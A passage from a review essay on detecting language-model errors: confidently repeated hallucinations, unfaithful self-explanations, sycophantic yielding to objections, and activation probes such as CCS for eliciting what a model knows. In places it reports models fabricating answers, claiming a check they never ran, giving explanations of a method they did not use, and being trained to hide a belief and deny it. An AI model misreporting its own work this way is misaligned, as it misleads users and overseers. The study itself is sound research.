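|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Vary | High | Consistency checks, judges |
| Entrenched | Agree | High | Judges with independent training |
| Confabulation | Vary | Low | All three |
| Knotted | Agree | Low | Token probabilities, judges |

Among the mixed types, drift can arise when one word of a sentence, such as a year, is a guess but almost all the others are predictable, which keeps the average probability high. An answer can be knotted when the model can word the same wrong claim in many ways, each improbable on its own.

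Chauhan tested the scheme on Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 15 scoring methods and up to 500 questions from each of four sets. One test was whether answers to different kinds of question fell into the predicted cells. Questions about obscure people and things should produce confabulation, and confabulation was the most common type for all three models (38% to 50%). Questions about famous ones should produce entrenched errors, and 53% to 87% of the answers fell into that cell.

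That second result is weaker than it looks, because the cells include correct answers as well as wrong ones. When a model has learned a famous person's occupation, its answer is also stable and confident, so it falls in the same cell as an entrenched error. There were also only 45 such questions, and for GPT-4o and Gemini the distribution did not differ clearly from that for ordinary questions.

The scores fit the calculation for the two hypothetical models. On TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B answered 59% of the questions correctly, and the best consistency check reached an AUROC of 0.81. GPT-4o and Gemini answered 80% and 83% correctly, and the best check reached only 0.65 and 0.66.

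Combining signals catches some errors that a single signal misses. The detector in *Beyond Output Confidence* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses both a measure of answer stability and a measure of output uncertainty, and it beat methods that use uncertainty alone on three sets of questions. Under Chauhan's scheme, such a combination should help with drift and knotted errors, which only one of the two signals detects, but not with entrenched errors, which neither detects.

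### Questions that nobody can answer

All 15 methods failed on unanswerable questions. Chauhan put 500 of these questions, from the SelfAware dataset, to each of three models and counted a reply as right only if it admitted uncertainty, for example with "I don't know". By this standard, 88% to 93% of the replies were fabrications. The best AUROC was 0.59 for Llama and 0.53 for each of the other two models, and 13 of the 15 methods scored below 0.5 on GPT-4o. When GPT-4o assessed its own replies, the AUROC was 0.33, so in about two out of three pairs it rated a fabrication as more likely to be true than an admission of ignorance.

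Chauhan's explanation is that the models fabricate confidently and repeatably, which leaves no variation for a method to detect, and that the judges also lack the answer. His evidence for the repetition is good only for Llama, where 62% of the replies were both stable and confident. For GPT-4o and Gemini, his consistency measure checked whether samples matched word for word. None did, so every reply scored 0, and his rule then classified them all as consistent. The low AUROCs for those two models are real, but they don't show that the models repeated their fabrications.

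The grading also relied on matching set phrases, so a reply that rejected the question in other words counted as a fabrication. Only 36 to 60 replies per model counted as admissions, so each AUROC has a margin of error of up to about 0.1.

Llama's activations held slightly more information. Chauhan trained activation probes on TriviaQA answers and applied them to the unanswerable questions. A probe on the last of the network's 32 layers scored 0.43, no better than chance, but one on the eighth layer reached 0.63. Of the four layers he tried, only the eighth stayed above chance after he corrected for multiple comparisons.

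He recommends screening out unanswerable questions before scoring any replies. This is hard because a question can be unanswerable for the model but ordinary for everyone else. Whether the bias check took place is such a question if no record of it ever reached the user's model.

### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

A model may also repeat a wrong answer to a question it answers correctly under another prompt, as Gemma did with the pentahedron. Simhi and colleagues counted a model as able to answer a question if it was right in all six attempts, one at temperature 0 and five at 0.5. They then asked again in a different setting, such as a request to be factual, a dialogue between two students, or a prompt that already contained wrong answers to other questions. The models got 4% to 24% of these questions wrong, most often when the prompt contained wrong answers.

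Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, measured how certain the models were when they made such errors. They used the dialogue between students and a new prompt in the voice of a child who needs help with a school project. Their three measures of certainty were the probability of the answer's first word, the gap between that probability and the next most likely word's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were on the certain side of the threshold.

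These high-certainty errors recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, 27% of the questions that led to one under either prompt did so under both, compared with about 4% for randomly chosen errors. Gemma 2 was at least as certain of its errors with 27 billion parameters as with 9 billion, so greater size did not remove them.

Some consistently wrong answers persist however many times the same prompt is sampled, but disappear when the prompt changes. In earlier experiments, Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to be entirely factual regardless of any issues in the text. This corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on questions the model could answer, but at most about 3% of those on questions it had never answered correctly. A stability probe that varies the prompt may therefore expose errors on questions the model can answer.

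### Why a wrong answer repeats

Tan and colleagues leave the causes open, but suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from the later stages of training, and there is evidence for both.

TruthfulQA is a set of questions about widespread myths. Ganesh and colleagues found that most of the models' errors on it persisted when the prompt changed, whereas a much larger share of errors varied on Med-HALT, where accuracy was similarly low. They also tested four uncertainty-based detectors with 16 models. On TruthfulQA, all four clearly separated stable answers from unstable ones, but none gave significantly different scores to right and wrong answers. If a myth is common enough in the training data, the model repeats it as consistently as a fact.

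A model can also be consistently wrong about subjects that barely appear in its training data. Chauhan observed that GPT-4o and Gemini, when asked for an obscure person's occupation, sometimes gave the most common answer to questions of that form, such as "politician", and repeated it confidently. The answer came from the form of the question, so it stayed the same when the question was asked again.

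Scoring rules may encourage models to guess. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Training towards such scores would teach a model to answer every question, but would not by itself explain why it gives the same guess each time.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, attribute this to post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that only continues text into an assistant. They compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions (the assistants) on 22,267 factual questions and counted the wrong answers to which a model assigned an average word probability of at least 0.95. The base models each produced between 38 and 104 such errors, and the tuned versions between 560 and 2,061.

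The tuned models also gave more right answers with high confidence, so the useful comparison is the share of confident answers that were wrong. For Mistral-7B, tuning raised it from 4% to 25%. When Huang and colleagues drew ten new samples for each of the tuned models' confident errors, all ten repeated the same wrong answer in 68% of cases. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 on the base models and 0.51 on the tuned ones.

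The size of the increase depends on the set-up. Qwen3-8B made 35 times as many confident errors after tuning in one comparison and 10 times as many in another. Part of the increase comes from the chat format, but when the tuned models received the same bare prompts as the base models, they still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models.

Huang and colleagues trace the effect to preference training, which teaches a model to make the preferred answer in each pair more probable than the rejected one. The usual objective rewards widening this gap without limit, so further training can raise the model's certainty even if it has learned nothing about the subject. People also tend to prefer assertive answers. To test this, they trained Mistral-7B with the usual objective and with one that caps the gap. After eight passes through the data, the usual objective had led to 2,409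 confident errors and the capped one to 1,559, so most of the errors remained. Because only the objective differed, this is better evidence of a cause than a comparison between finished models.

Developers also train different models on much the same text, so a myth that one model has learned may be entrenched in another. The 9.6% overlap between Qwen and Llama suggests this is uncommon for short factual answers, at least for that pair. On multiple-choice science questions, though, Ding found that the two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong options as the GPT models more often than expected by chance.

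## Right answers that fail the probes

Besides letting consistently wrong answers through, probes can reject right ones, most often when a user asks for an explanation. Khan and Prithula's procedure probe rests on the premise that a genuine process usually has coherent steps, while an invented one is vague or circular. That premise is reasonable for a bias check, which somebody has to carry out in a certain order. But people and language models get many things right without following steps they could list, and they can list steps they did not follow.

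### Facts without a procedure

A person who knows that Austin is the capital of Texas did not work it out, so she has no steps to report, though she may remember where she learned it. Finding the capital of the state that contains Dallas, however, requires combining two facts. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers traced part of this computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model first represented that Dallas is in Texas, then connected this with Austin being the capital of Texas. When the researchers swapped its internal representation of Texas for that of California, the answer changed to Sacramento.

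Asking for steps therefore suits the question about Dallas. If asked for the steps behind the plain fact, the model can reply that it simply recalls the fact, or it can add related claims, such as the year Austin became the capital, which need checking just as much.

Anthropic found that Claude declines to answer questions by default, and that a "known entity" feature turns off this default for names Claude has learned about, such as Michael Jordan. Sometimes the feature misfires on a name that Claude recognises but knows nothing else about, and Claude then makes up an answer. Neither the recalled answer nor the invented one comes from a sequence of steps, so asking for the steps cannot tell them apart.

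### Skills that their owners cannot describe

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term *tacit knowledge* for what people know but cannot put into words. His best-known example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, keeping her balance through a series of slight curves. She follows a rule that Polanyi stated in *Personal Knowledge* (1958): for a given tilt, the curvature of the path is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist could state this rule, and memorising it would not help a beginner stay upright. An examiner who took a missing or vague procedure as a sign that someone could not ride would fail nearly every cyclist.

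People who cannot describe how they did something often explain it anyway. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No shopper mentioned the position, and nearly all of them denied that it had mattered. In other experiments, participants' explanations of their own behaviour resembled the guesses of people who had only read a description of the situation. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on the same common-sense theories of why people do things.

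Psychologists also study tacit skills with artificial grammars, hidden rules that generate strings of letters. After seeing enough valid strings, people can recognise new ones better than chance even though they can't state the rules. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 finding by Ryan Liu and colleagues that language models, too, do worse on such tasks when they reason before answering.

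### When reasoning lowers accuracy

Asking a model for its reasons can change its answer. Suppose a model classifies a string of letters correctly, then reasons its way to the opposite verdict when the user asks it to explain. The first answer would fail a stability probe even though it was correct.

Newer models still show the effect on some tasks. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tested operations on individual characters, Qwen3.6-27B was more accurate with its thinking mode off when the prompt included one worked example, and for Gemma4-31B the mode made little difference. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) found that poorly structured reasoning introduced irrelevant or misleading ideas in games where the model had to infer a rule. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that on trick questions about everyday physics or the scope of a word, the first intuition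 is sometimes right and long deliberation can lead the model to abandon it.

The harm from requesting more reasoning is clearest on questions without a definite answer. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) measured how often a model recognised that a question was undetermined. The rate was 77.1% for direct answers and fell with each increase in requested reasoning, to 62.1%. On questions with a definite answer, accuracy was 83.7% for direct answers and, on average, stayed within two percentage points of that with reasoning.

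On most problems that take several steps, though, reasoning helps. In *AstroAlertBench* (2026), a test of classifying astronomical observations, reasoning added 7 to 12 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and the largest Qwen3.5 model. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* compared two models with thinking on and off on the same 1,037 law-school admission questions. GPT-5 got 38 questions right only with thinking on and three right only with it off. For Claude Opus 4, the numbers were 33 and seven.

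If a direct answer and a reasoned answer disagree and one of them is right, it is usually the reasoned one on a law-school problem but probably the direct one on an artificial grammar, even though the disagreement looks the same in both cases.

### Correct answers with thin reasons

A model may also explain an answer badly despite being able to explain it. Brom, Di Oliveira and Weigang (2026), in *Trait and Consistency Evaluation*, report that 17.8% of correct answers lacked adequate justification. They put 135 multiple-choice questions to five models under three kinds of prompt, and repeated each combination five times. The same five models then scored the depth of reasoning in every response from 0 to 10, and a correct answer counted as inadequately justified if it scored below 4.

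The 17.8% conflicts with the paper's other statistics. In every model's row, the average depth score for correct answers was between 8.0 and 8.6, and the standard deviation was at most 1.26. By Cantelli's inequality, at most about 9% of the scores can then be below 4, whatever the shape of the distribution. In the row for the median of the five judges, the lowest score for a correct answer is 5.0, which would make the share below 4 zero. Brom and colleagues name GPT-4o-mini as one of the main sources of shallow correct answers, but the lowest score for a correct answer in its row is also 5.0.

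The scores are also a doubtful measure of justification. Three people rated 135 of the responses on the same scale, and their median scores had almost no rank correlation with the judges' scores (−0.016). One of the three prompts asked only for a "brief explanation", so a short reply to it may simply have followed the instruction.

The paper contains a clear example of the problem. GPT-4.1-nano correctly answered a question about electrodes in a beaker, but its explanation was little more than that the set-up "shows conduction in the solution", with no mention of ions or of why the other options were wrong. The judges' scores ranged from 2 to 7 and averaged about 4.7, so even this explanation would not count as inadequate by its average score.

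The judges rated the reasoning behind wrong answers almost as highly as the reasoning behind right ones, with averages of 7.8 and 8.3. The correlation between depth and correctness was about 0.33. By this measure, an explanation's depth is weak evidence of whether its claim is correct.

A model can also give a correct answer when its written reasoning contains an error. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes "silent error corrections", in which a model corrects a mistake internally but leaves it in the written steps. Someone who checked those steps carefully would find a real mistake and reject a correct answer.

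### Good explanations of a different process

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the sum, and the other works out the last digit exactly, since 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. But when a user asks how it got there, the model describes the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without that guide. The model resembles Nisbett and Wilson's participants, whose explanations came from commonly held ideas and not from observing themselves.

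In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three other models use another method not taught in school. The models represent numbers along a helix and add them in a way that resembles moving the hand of a clock.

When a user asks Claude how it got the sum 95, it describes the method taught in school, which is correct, so the explanation passes the probe. The pass is justified as a check on the sum, because the school method proves the answer however the model found it. But it is a mistake to treat the pass as evidence that the model used that method, and the same may be true when the model describes a bias check it claims to have run.

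A model can give similar explanations for answers it computed in very different ways. When Claude had to work out the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers found the intermediate step, the square root of 64, inside the model. When it had to give the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. When the prompt contained a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint, choosing steps that led to that answer. The researchers' method captures only part of the computation even for short prompts, so it may have missed calculations that did take place.

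Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects the process that actually produced the answer. They can test this without looking inside the model, and *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists the usual ways:

- Ask for the answer without any reasoning. If it is the same, the reasoning may have been unnecessary.
- Insert an error into the reasoning. If the answer depends on the reasoning, it should change.
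- Replace the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer survives, the content of the reasoning did not matter.
- Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. The answer should stay the same.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether the individual steps that 16 frontier models wrote were necessary to their answers. For Claude Opus, at most 15% of the steps were necessary on any of six tasks, although it got 86% to 96% of the answers right. On school mathematics problems, 54% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's steps were necessary, as were 88% of o4-mini's. An unnecessary step may still be correct, since a model that can solve an easy problem at once does not need its working. But a user who reads the steps of a model that doesn't need them learns little about how it reached its answer.

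Written reasoning is more informative when the model depends on it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often use a hint in the prompt without mentioning it, and that some keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. It also cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), another study found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, though that study tested only one type of hint on one set of questions.

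### "Are you sure?"

Users often object to an answer without asking for reasons. An objection without an argument adds no information about the question, so a stability probe treats a change of answer as a failure. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes *unsupported yielding*, in which a model gives up a right answer although the user has offered no evidence, from *rational updating*, in which it corrects a wrong answer once it has relevant evidence. But a bare objection can also lead a model to correct itself by prompting it to work through the question again.

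In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) measured both effects in four small open models. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, and the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model then wrote a free reply and gave a final answer. Lee varied the maximum number of tokens in the free reply. MMLU is a broad knowledge test, and ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions.

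| Model and questions | Longest reply | Right at first | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers repaired | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 59.0% | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |
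| OLMo-2 7B, ARC-Challenge | 1,024 tokens | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

The gains for the Qwen models with long replies are statistically significant, but the other three changes in the table could be due to chance.

Whether objecting helps depends on how many right answers there are to lose. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, k the share of right answers that the model drops, and c the share of wrong ones that it repairs. The change in accuracy is

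(1 − a) × c − a × k

Objecting to a model's answers raises its accuracy only if its starting accuracy, a, is below c/(c + k). For OLMo-2 on the science questions, the break-even point is 74.2%. The model started at 76.6%, so it lost slightly more right answers than it gained.

To judge a first answer by whether it changes, a user needs to know how much more often wrong answers change than right ones. On 1,000 MMLU questions, Qwen3-4B with long replies changed 90 of its 660 right answers and corrected 147 of its 340 wrong ones. At most 38% of the changed answers were therefore right at first, compared with 66% of all first answers. The share is lower if some wrong answers changed to other wrong ones. With replies of at most 96 tokens, the model changed 55 right answers and corrected 42 wrong ones, which raises the upper limit to 57%. A change is clear evidence against the first answer after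 a long reply, but it may mean very little after a short one.

These false fails occurred even when the model was confident. Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers to which it had assigned a probability of at least 90%. Politeness can also cause false fails. OLMo-2 began about 80% of its replies to MMLU questions with a concession, such as an apology, but kept about 80% of its right answers. An evaluator who counted the concession as a retreat would have rejected most of those right answers.

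Smaller models yield more to objections. The two in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) dropped 42% and 43% of their right answers under various objections and corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) found that the ratio of dropped to corrected answers fell as models grew, in both families tested, and reached one to one at 7 to 8 billion parameters, contrary to its preregistered prediction that models of every size would drop more answers than they corrected.

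Frontier models differ from one another more than this trend suggests. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran about 760,000 tests on eleven of them, comparing each objection with the same conversation without it. On questions with known answers, which were calculations over many rounds, two Claude models behaved in opposite ways. Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points when the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently and by 65 points after a mild challenge. Under most of the polite objections, 70% to 91% of its replies contained visible calculations, compared with 15% without an objection, and most of the recalculations ended on the correct side. Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points when the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently. In one conversation, it had worked correctly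 through 54 rounds, but when the user disagreed, it announced a recalculation, showed none, and gave a wrong value.

The wording of an objection also affects how often a model changes its answer. On moral questions, which have no answer key, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often after a mild challenge. For Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. A model that keeps its answer after "are you sure?" may therefore change it after "I think it's the opposite", and a stability probe that uses only one of these objections will miss this.

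### How elaboration hides errors

Asking for more reasoning can also make a wrong answer harder to detect. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) compared eight hallucination detectors on ordinary answers and on answers to prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. They used three such prompts, four models, four datasets and two ways of deciding which answers were right, for a total of 768 comparisons. The detector's AUROC was lower with the reasoning prompt in 440 of them, or 57%. One would expect about half if the prompts had no effect, and the count does not show how large the drops were.

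Their multiple-choice experiments give a better idea of the size of the effect. With step-by-step prompting, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU rose from 81% to 92%, while the AUROC of its answer probabilities fell from 0.80 to 0.76. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy rose from 90.5% to 97.7% and the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.77, though the 0.77 is imprecise because only about 27 wrong answers remained. The model generally became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. Some of the drop in AUROC probably also occurred because the remaining errors were the ones that reasoning could not correct.

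One of Cheng and colleagues' examples shows how the effect works. Asked which film was Walter Matthau's first, a model gave a wrong answer. Under a prompt that broke the problem into smaller ones, the model cited "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", and its reported certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0, although this justification added no information. Repeated sampling still gave some warning, because the right answer, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in three of 15 samples for one detector and one of 20 for another.

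Cheng and colleagues conclude that self-evaluation methods degrade most and that methods based on comparing samples are more robust. Their counts only roughly support this. Out of 96 comparisons per detector, two detectors that compare samples got worse in 48 and 56, and one that asks a language model whether the samples support the answer got worse in 68. But a detector that uses the model's attention patterns and no extra samples got worse in only 41.

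Plausible wording can also mislead language models that act as judges. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that a source with faulty numbers influenced models about as much as a sound one, as long as the description of its method sounded plausible. This held for three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B, with thinking on or off. A judge grading replies to a procedure probe could make the same mistake and pass an invented bias check because its steps sound right, even if its figures are impossible.

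Length is no better as a guide. In a test of relational reasoning in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), every thinking model wrote more on the questions it got wrong, by 0.8 to 2 standard deviations, while people spent slightly less time on the questions they got wrong. Hard questions probably cause both the extra text and the errors. Invented answers are often the most detailed, so users can't rely on vagueness to spot them.

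### Defending an early mistake

If a model begins with a wrong answer, it then writes its explanation with that answer in its context. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Muru Zhang and colleagues studied questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then made further false claims to support it. For example, GPT-4 wrongly stated that 9,677 is not prime and added that it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. When the researchers presented such false claims on their own, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

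The models could therefore often identify the supporting claim as false, but produced it anyway because it fitted what they had already written. Anthropic observed a related pressure in Claude. After a trick prompt led the model to start writing dangerous instructions, features that promote grammar and consistency pushed it to finish the sentence before it refused to continue.

Huang and Zhang tested how well a written derivation protects an answer already in the conversation. They replaced Sonnet 4.6's answers to the calculation problems with prepared ones. When the prepared text contained the full, correct working, objections made the model abandon the right answer only 4 to 6 percentage points more often than it did without objections. With just the final value and verdict, the increase was 17 to 32 points. They then corrupted one round of the working so that it led to a wrong answer.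 After a challenge, the model gave up this answer 29 to 41 points less often than a wrong value without any working. Sonnet 4.6 still corrected the faulty working in 57% of its replies to one objection and 38% of its replies to the other. The effect may not be general, because the protection from correct working was unclear on a fresh set of problems and Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern under one objection.

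People have a similar weakness. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's view that human reasoning serves mainly to justify oneself and persuade others. On this view, someone who deliberates alone is more likely to entrench an opinion than correct it, and reasoning works best when people evaluate one another's arguments.

This gives users a reason to check a supporting claim by asking the model about it in a new conversation. A user who asks "Is 9,677 divisible by 13?" there leaves out the wrong answer that the claim was meant to support. Asking for more detail in the old conversation invites the model to give further support for that answer. A new conversation does not help if the model has learned the supporting claim as a fact, as with a common myth.

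### Caution without disbelief

The best defence of asking for explanations is that they give people something to check, which holds even if wrong claims are just as easy to explain. Brom and colleagues compare a model's reasoning to a legal opinion or a medical diagnosis, where people audit the written justification regardless of the thinking behind it. If a doctor is right but can't give reasons, her colleagues have nothing to examine and may sensibly refuse to operate on her word alone.

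A user can have good reason not to act on a claim even if it is probably true. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of a model's claims of a certain kind are true, and that it can adequately explain 70% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones. If it cannot adequately explain a claim, the odds that the claim is true fall from 4 to 1 to 3 to 1, because 30% of true claims and 40% of false ones lack an adequate explanation. The claim is still 75% likely to be true. But if acting on a false claim would harm the user ten times as much as acting on a true one would help her, she should act only if the probability is above 10/11, or about 91%. At 80%, the probability was already too low before she asked for an explanation, and an explanation she could check would have been one way to raise it.

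An explanation that uses the school method for adding 36 and 59 lets the user check the answer on paper, even though Claude did not use that method. When there is no explanation, she can look up a recalled fact or judge a skill by its results on similar cases.

For some claims, a model's failure to explain is good evidence that the claim is false. For example, if a model claims to have run a bias check earlier in the same conversation, the record of that check would still be available to it. If it cannot list the steps, it most likely never ran the check.

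## Using coherence to extract what a model knows

The probes described so far judge one claim at a time by what the model writes about it. Other methods take hundreds or thousands of claims at once and search for the set of true-or-false labels that fits together best. Their developers hope that a model has absorbed a great deal of accurate information, even where its answers don't reflect it, and that the best-fitting labels will match that information. If so, the labels could answer questions that no person can.

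### A statement and its negation

Exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) uses this rule in a method called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). CCS pairs each yes-or-no question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and runs both texts through the model. A probe then converts the model's activations for each text into a probability that the text is true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text.

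Training an activation probe usually requires questions with known answers. CCS replaces them with a loss, a number that training makes as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand part, the consistency term, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 to everything. The right-hand part, the confidence term, penalizes this because it is zero only when one of the probabilities is 0.

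| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A probe could also get a low loss by detecting whether a text ends in "Yes" or "No". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activations of the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts.

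The last two rows of the table have the same loss but opposite answers, so the loss cannot determine which output means "true". Burns and colleagues try both readings on test questions with known answers and keep the more accurate one. Their evaluation therefore uses one bit of ground truth, and no probe can score below 50%.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted so that they chose each option equally often, and 83.7% for probes trained on known answers. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, which lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS applied to the same model stayed above 82%, so the probe seemed to detect what the model knew rather than what it was about to write.

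### Why a low loss proves little

The loss depends only on p⁺ and p⁻, so a probe can minimize it by tracking something other than truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the property holds and the reverse when it doesn't. The two numbers would always add up to 1 and the smaller would always be 0, so the loss would be zero, the same as for a perfect truth detector.

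Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove this for every such property. They also prove, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, that for any probe, including an imperfect one, and any way of labelling the questions, there is another probe with the same loss that produces those labels. The last two rows of the table suggest why. Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ reverses the answer without changing the loss, and one can swap them on some questions and not others. For 1,000 questions, that gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets of labels with the same loss.

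These theorems describe which probes are possible, but not which one training will find. A real probe is a simple function of the activations, so it can detect only features that the model represents in a simple way, and truth might be the most prominent of them. To test this, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues added competing features to the prompts. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many of the probes separated the two words perfectly.

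A more realistic version of the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, which was also random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the tone of the review, although they may only have detected whether her word matched the one at the end of the text. In a subtler experiment on sorting texts by topic, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but it stated no opinion on the text being sorted. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

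The consistency rule may also have contributed little to CCS's original success. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the activations vary most, doesn't use the rule, but it made much the same predictions as CCS on the same pairs of texts.

### Truth and what most people believe

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested CCS on plain sentences and their negations, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". With LLaMA 30B, their probes reached losses as low as 0.003 but were right at most 57% of the time. In the layer with the lowest loss, the probe gave an average probability of 0.99 to sentences without a negation and 0.01 to sentences with one. It had learned to detect the word "not", even though the researchers had subtracted each group's average activation to prevent this.

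Levinstein and Herrmann argue that the problem would remain even if the subtraction worked, because properties other than truth obey the same laws of probability. One of their examples is "true and commonly believed". The probability that a claim has this property and the probability that it lacks it add up to 1. The example is weaker than it looks, because a probe applies the same test to a sentence and to its negation. If the true sentence is not commonly believed, neither sentence has the property, and the loss is high.

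Their other example, "believed by most people", avoids this difficulty. If most people believe a statement, most people reject its negation, so the property flips almost as reliably as truth does. But it gives the wrong answer on common myths.

Stricter coherence rules would exclude some probes that track something other than knowledge. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) extends the loss from pairs to larger sets of related claims, each in several wordings. For example, a probe should assign at least as high a probability to a river flowing through France as to the same river flowing through Paris. This test would exclude a probe that counts letters, but not one that tracks the opinions of a coherent person. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues point out that a model needs to represent the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people in order to predict what they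 write. They expect those representations to satisfy any consistency rule that knowledge satisfies. This is the isolation objection applied to activations. Herrmann and Levinstein's later proposal, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), accordingly makes coherence one requirement among several, alongside accuracy.

Some of the apparent hidden knowledge may not exist. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of two small models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with those of activation probes trained on known answers. The probes were more accurate in all six comparisons, by between 0.7 and 20.6 percentage points. Much of this advantage came from questions on which the model was unsure, where the probes' probabilities reflected the uncertainty better. Only one of the three sets of questions had many cases in which the model was confidently wrong and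 the probe confidently right.

The doubt remains for larger models. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with up to a trillion parameters. When a prompt told the models to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models. But the detectors that used activations or word probabilities did much worse on models trained to hold a hidden belief and deny it. Cooney concludes that such detectors cannot yet support confident claims about what a model believes.

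### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), adds a much more demanding condition to the logical rules. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), works with base models and requires the labels to have *mutual predictability*: the model should be able to infer each label from all the others. To measure this, they put the other examples and their labels into the prompt and record the probability that the model assigns to the remaining label. A whole set of labels gets the score

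score = α × Σ log P(label | its example, all other labelled examples) − contradictions

The sum runs over all the examples, and α sets how much predictability counts relative to logical consistency. The logical rules are that two different answers to the same problem cannot both be right, and that if reply A is better than reply B, then B is not better than A.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

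1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
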